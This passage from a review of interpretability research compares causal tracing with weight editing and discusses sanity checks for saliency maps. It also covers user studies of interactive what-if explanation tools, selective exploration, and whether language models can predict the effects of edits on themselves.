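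Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Similarly, in the toy classifier, the word "not" makes "not good film" negative, but raising the learned value of "good" from 2 to 4 changes the score from −2 to +2 without changing the value of "not". They conclude that tracing is still informative about which internal states carry a fact during a run, but that this is a different question from which weights an editor needs to change.

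An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. They edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. In the original model, "South" became the leading next-word candidate at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was already leading at layer 24, which suggests that the model produced the new answer differently from the old one.

Wang and Veitch found even weaker links between location and editing. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Simple edits worked much better on the heads whose states best separated true answers from false ones than on random heads. But once they optimised the edits, editing random heads was often just as effective, and about as effective as fine-tuning that wasn't limited to particular heads. They then optimised edits to 24 heads one at a time, and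 five of these edits each matched fine-tuning. None of those five heads had stood out as encoding truthfulness. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made, at least when the edit is powerful.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend a role for localisation. They agree that methods which only measure a component's effect on the output, such as causal tracing, help little in choosing what to edit. They instead looked for the layers that retrieve a fact about the subject, such as which sport an athlete plays, by checking where the fact became readable from the model's internal states. They then edited only those layers.

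The advantage appeared when they tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes. Their method exceeded the others by more than 40% in how often the model gave the new answer. They also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half would return. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers. However, most methods did about equally well when the edit changed the sport of every player in one sport, and finding the retrieval layers took manual analysis. Still, the results suggest that knowing what a component computes (the fourth premise) is more useful for editing a model than knowing that the output depends on that component.

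More recent work also finds that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that tracing identified the best position in the text, the last token of the subject's name. But the best layers only overlapped with the traced ones and didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients to choose the layer.

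### Using one level to check the other

Weight edits can test explanations of how a model uses its inputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an explanation's sensitivity to input changes from its sensitivity to model changes. Users generally want an explanation to stay much the same after a tiny input change that doesn't affect the prediction. But the explanation should change if someone destroys what the model has learned.

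Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most for a prediction. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new maps with the originals. Maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, didn't, so they can't show what the network learned.

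In an Integrated Gradients map of a bird picture, the bird's outline remained visible after much of the network had been randomised. But when positive and negative signs were taken into account, the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, also produced images much like some of the saliency maps. A map can therefore look convincing because it traces the object's outline, regardless of what the network is doing.

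A second test compares explanations of the original network with explanations of a new one, trained on the same images with shuffled labels until it memorised the wrong answers. An explanation that looks the same for both networks can't depend on the relationship between images and their correct labels.

These tests can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one, since a map that changes with the weights may still be wrong. Even a failed test is open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points out that random weights may make the network's output less smooth and its slopes noisier. A map could then change because of the noise,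 whether or not it had been a good explanation. Researchers still use the test, for example on an image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

Tan developed a less drastic version that works at both levels. It hides random parts of an image, or random groups of weights, thousands of times. It then scores how closely the parts that most affect the prediction match those that most affect the explanation, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). For images of handwritten digits, almost all the methods scored above 0.6 when Tan hid parts of the image, but only 0.14 to 0.32 when Tan hid weights. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, because there is no natural way to divide the weights of a densely connected layer into groups. Hiding many weights or image parts at once can also push the model off-distribution.

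Editing the input can test the effects of a weight edit. The toy classifier still responds to "not" after the word's learned value is set to 0. It scores "good film" at 6.67 and "not good film" at only 4, because "not" keeps its share of the attention. Guo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for a larger version of this test and found edits that worked only for the original wording.

The same approach works for claims about where a model stores a fact. Benz and colleagues traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with one phrasing, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. Someone editing the model who had tried only one phrasing would have had no reason to doubt the result.

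## What people learn by changing things themselves

A fixed explanation answers a question that its designer chose. Someone who suspects that a loan model penalises young applicants may want to know what it would predict if a particular applicant were 40, but get a chart of the most important variables instead. An interactive tool lets them change the age, rerun the model and see the new prediction within seconds, which often suggests what to try next. Research on education also gives reason to expect a benefit. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites 2007 work by Evans and Gibbons in which interactive multimedia lessons led to deeper learning than static ones.

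The benefit depends on whether the user thinks of a useful test and interprets the result correctly. Experiments suggest that non-experts often fail to do this.

### Admissions, car insurance and criminal defendants

The clearest evidence in favour comes from Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They trained a linear model to sort applicants to a US graduate school into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", using 15 attributes. They then recruited people online and randomly assigned each person to one of five web pages. Some pages let people edit an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, while others let them browse applicants but not edit them. Some also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control page listed only the attributes.

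199 people answered 12 questions about the model, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Most people would guess that better grades help even if they had learned nothing about the model, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes and asked what effect raising each one would have.

| Web page | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
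| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable applicants | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Editable applicants and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

People who could edit gave 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers on average than those who couldn't, and took a little over four minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report differences of 2.06 answers and 4.75 minutes, apparently because they combined the control group with one of the fixed groups for this comparison. People who could edit also rated their own understanding slightly higher. None of the pages affected how much people trusted the algorithm.

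Some of the gain may come from the extra time. Cheng and colleagues also say that people spent the time using the pages to answer the questions, so those who could edit the applicants may have looked up some answers by making the edit described in the question. Being able to look up answers this way is useful in practice, but it isn't the same as having learned how the model works.

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, found that letting people explore an explanation raised their satisfaction but not their scores on a true-or-false test. In a laboratory, 80 people advised a fictional customer about the price a model had calculated for her car insurance. Everyone saw how much each variable had raised or lowered the price, according to SHAP. Half of them could also reorder the variables and look up what the customer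 would pay if one variable had a different value, such as another model of car. Everyone then judged 22 statements as true or false, or said they didn't know. The average score was 14.7 with the extra features and 15.1 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Satisfaction was significantly higher with the features, at 4.53 compared with 4.11 on a six-point scale.

Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect little openness from insurers and so appreciate any explanation they get. That could explain the higher satisfaction but not the lack of learning. The different results are more likely due to the questions participants were asked. Cheng and colleagues asked what would happen if an attribute changed, which an edit shows directly. Many of the questions about Marianne concerned whether a variable had affected her price and in which direction, which the basic version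 already showed.

The largest experiment tested whether editing helps people make better decisions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants used data on criminal defendants to predict, for example, whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and the most important variables. Others could also change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. Each person judged 20 cases, half of which were unlike the model's training data.

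People were no more accurate with the interactive version than with the static one in any of the tasks, and no better at rejecting the model's wrong predictions, though they rated the interactive help as more useful in both tasks about defendants. These tasks were a harder test than the admissions quiz. Editing an input shows what the model would predict, but participants had to predict what a defendant would do, so someone could understand the model perfectly and still not know when it was wrong.

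The interactive version may also have drawn attention to the wrong variables. Liu and colleagues asked people which three variables had most influenced their predictions about defendants. In one dataset, those who had used the interactive version chose age and type of offense more often, and prior convictions less often. In the other, they chose race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues say this suggests that interaction might reinforce existing biases, but they present the analysis as exploratory. Race was among the three variables most strongly correlated with the outcome in the second dataset, so choosing it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

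In a pilot with 15 students, some hardly touched the controls and others played with them at length. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues then added a video that showed an example, and a reminder of how many cases the person had used the controls on. Accuracy still didn't improve, so showing people how to operate a tool may not be enough to teach them what to test with it.

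### Control without extra information

People who can edit usually see more of the model's behaviour than people who can't, so comparing them mixes the effect of control with the effect of information. Kölmel and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Their participants were 64 students of technical subjects, and the model was a random forest that predicted one of two outcomes from five variables, called A to E so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about the world. A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but didn't affect it.

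Participants had 30 minutes to work out these relationships from ten cases. For any case they could request sets of ten counterfactuals, as often as they liked. The software searched for altered versions of the case that flipped the prediction while keeping this sum small:

w_A × (change in A / range of A) + … + w_E × (change in E / range of E)

Increases and decreases in a variable both count as positive amounts. The smaller a variable's weight w, the more readily the search changes that variable. One group always got counterfactuals found with equal weights. For a second group, the software chose the weights at random before each search and sometimes excluded a variable. The third group set the weights and exclusions themselves, using five sliders.

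These sliders changed the search that generated the explanations but not the model, and participants couldn't enter their own input values. The experiment therefore tests what happens when people control which explanations they see, not when they perturb a model and rerun it.

Afterwards, participants said which variables affected the outcome, predicted the outcome for three new cases, and chose the change most likely to flip the prediction in two other cases. These questions were worth ten points in total.

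| Average | Equal weights | Random weights | Weights set by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Cases selected plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

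People with sliders explored about twice as much as people with equal weights and found the work more demanding and frustrating, but objective understanding and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. The people with sliders also excluded a third of the variables on average, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make the task manageable.

The task was simple and scores were high in every group, so the sliders had little room to raise them. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the effect of sliders, compared with equal weights, between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 0.6. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this task, but a small one is possible.

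The groups also didn't have exactly the same information. The software displayed an error message if the settings were too restrictive, so a participant with sliders could exclude A, B and C, get an error, and infer that D and E alone can't flip the prediction. The group with equal weights couldn't run this test. Someone with a clear hypothesis could have learned a lot from a single request, so the extra exploration apparently wasn't guided by one.

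The group with equal weights was the most confident that it understood the algorithm, although it scored no better than the others. Kölmel and colleagues relate this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a complex system. Another possible reason is that the questionnaire asked about "the application's algorithm", which had an extra part to understand for people with sliders.

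Matching the information isolates the effect of control, but it also removes the main reason to use an interactive tool, which is to get information that a fixed explanation leaves out. The result is therefore compatible with the gains in the admissions experiment, though it counts against the idea that moving the controls is instructive in itself. Kölmel and colleagues recommend telling users what each adjustment could help them test, and starting from sensible defaults. They also cite a more favourable 2025 result by Suffian and colleagues, in which counterfactuals that took user feedback led to better objective understanding than those that didn't.

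### Editing images, and what experts do

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) watched 24 people use explanations of a model that identifies birds. One version let people edit the picture through six menus, for example by changing a red wing to a blue one, and see how the prediction and its explanation changed. Other versions let them hide less important parts of the explanation, or point at part of the bird to see its name.

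Half of the 24 participants found editing overwhelming, partly because several things could change at once. Still, 20 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used it to clear up a misunderstanding about the static explanation. In 61 of 72 trials with the menus, people made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between versions. The explanations were mock-ups, and people had only about two minutes with each, so the study is better evidence of how people approach editing than of what they learn from it.

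Panigrahi and colleagues suggest allowing only one edit at a time to make cause and effect clearer. This would probably make a tool less confusing, but like the single sliders described earlier, it would also hide every interaction between variables. A reasonable compromise might be to allow combinations only after the user has seen the effect of each edit separately.

The evidence about experts who change a model's internals is even weaker, because NLIZE's evaluation was informal. Panigrahi and colleagues cite 2019 work by Hohman and colleagues in which machine learning practitioners often used counterfactuals to answer questions and as a sanity check, but those practitioners changed inputs rather than internals. Experts usually start with a hypothesis and can write code to repeat an edit hundreds of times, so they may well learn more than the participants in these experiments. But they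 also have far more things to change, which makes it easier to find a striking result by accident.

### Remembering the striking edits

Suppose adding ten years to an applicant's age flips 5% of a loan model's decisions. Someone who tries this on 20 applicants has a 64% chance of seeing at least one flip. The flip is real and reproducible, but a user who forgets the other applicants may conclude that age often decides who gets a loan. People who already suspect this are likely to keep trying until they find a flip and then stop. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might likewise keep editing an image until the explanation fits their preconceptions.

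Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. One flip proves that the model *can* change a decision because of age alone, so an auditor looking for such cases is right to keep searching. But one flip is very little evidence of how often this happens.

A user who writes down "the score will fall" before a rerun can't easily decide afterwards that they expected it to rise. In the toy classifier, deleting "not" from "not good film" changes the classifier's prediction to positive, so a user might predict that deleting "not" from "not dull film" will do the same. The score does rise, from −10 to −6.67, but the classifier's prediction stays negative, and the user learns that their rule was too broad. Some evidence from a related field suggests that predicting first helps people learn. Panigrahi and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Kim, Reinecke and Hullman, which found that visualising one's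 own predictions improves recall and comprehension of data.

Software can also record every trial, including those that didn't change the prediction. The user then sees "1 flip in 20" instead of relying on memory. Kölmel and colleagues logged participants' requests so that they could analyze them, and an interface could just as easily show such a log to the user.

A log still consists of cases that the user chose. To find out how common an effect is, the user should apply the same edit to inputs drawn at random from cases they haven't looked at. With 100 new applicants, the change in age would flip about five decisions, showing that the effect is less common than it first seemed. The software can run this check in one step once the user has found an edit worth checking. The user should fix the edit and the measure of success first, because adjusting both after seeing the new results would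 be exploring again.

None of the experiments above tested these remedies, so their benefit for users of interactive tools is plausible but unproven. Predicting first also takes effort, and Kölmel and colleagues' results suggest that users have little to spare. Logging and fresh inputs require less effort from users because the software mostly automates them.

### Asking instead of editing

People who don't know which control to use might prefer to ask a question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built a dialogue system for this purpose, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. They argue that practitioners struggle with explanation methods because they don't know which one to choose or how to interpret the results. The system's dialogue engine adapts to any tabular dataset and any model trained on one.

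Asking questions in conversation saves users from finding the right slider, but the software has to interpret each question. If a user asks whether an applicant would have got the loan "with a better job", the software has to decide whether that means a higher income, a different occupation or both. If it chooses wrongly, the user gets a correct answer to a different question. The tests of automatically generated what-if interfaces showed that such mistakes can be hard to notice when everything appears to work. A dialogue system should therefore display the exact edit it made next to the answer. Conversation doesn't prevent selective exploration either, since users can keep rephrasing a question until they like the answer.

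People can also ask a language model how an edit would affect it without making the edit, but its answer may be wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether training improves such answers. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict how two kinds of change would affect the original.

Li and colleagues used two kinds of change. The first was patching, which copies an internal state from a run on one prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of", into a run on another, such as "Paris is the capital of". The trained copy of the model received a description of the patch and the replacement state, and had to predict whether the answer would change and to what. The second was removing a hint, such as "Hint: B", from a multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues call this input ablation, although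 it edits the prompt and leaves the model's components in place. In both tasks they balanced the examples so that the answer changed about half the time.

| Model making the prediction | Patching, fully correct | Removing a hint, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the answer changed in about half of all cases. Asking an ordinary language model what influenced its answer is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment.

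Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations. The lead is large for hints, but it may have a simpler explanation. Without the hint, a copy of Qwen would probably give much the same answer as the original, so it could predict well by answering the question itself, with no access to the original's computations. Llama would often give a different answer and so predict less accurately. For patching, the replacement state came from Qwen, which may have made it harder for Llama to use.

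Even after training, 36% of the predictions about patches and 17% of those about hints were wrong in some respect. Each prediction also takes at least one run of a model of the same size, so predicting the effect of a single edit saves little or no computation over making the edit and looking at the result. Predictions could still help someone who can't access a model's internals or needs a shortlist of edits to try. Li and colleagues advise checking the predictions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.
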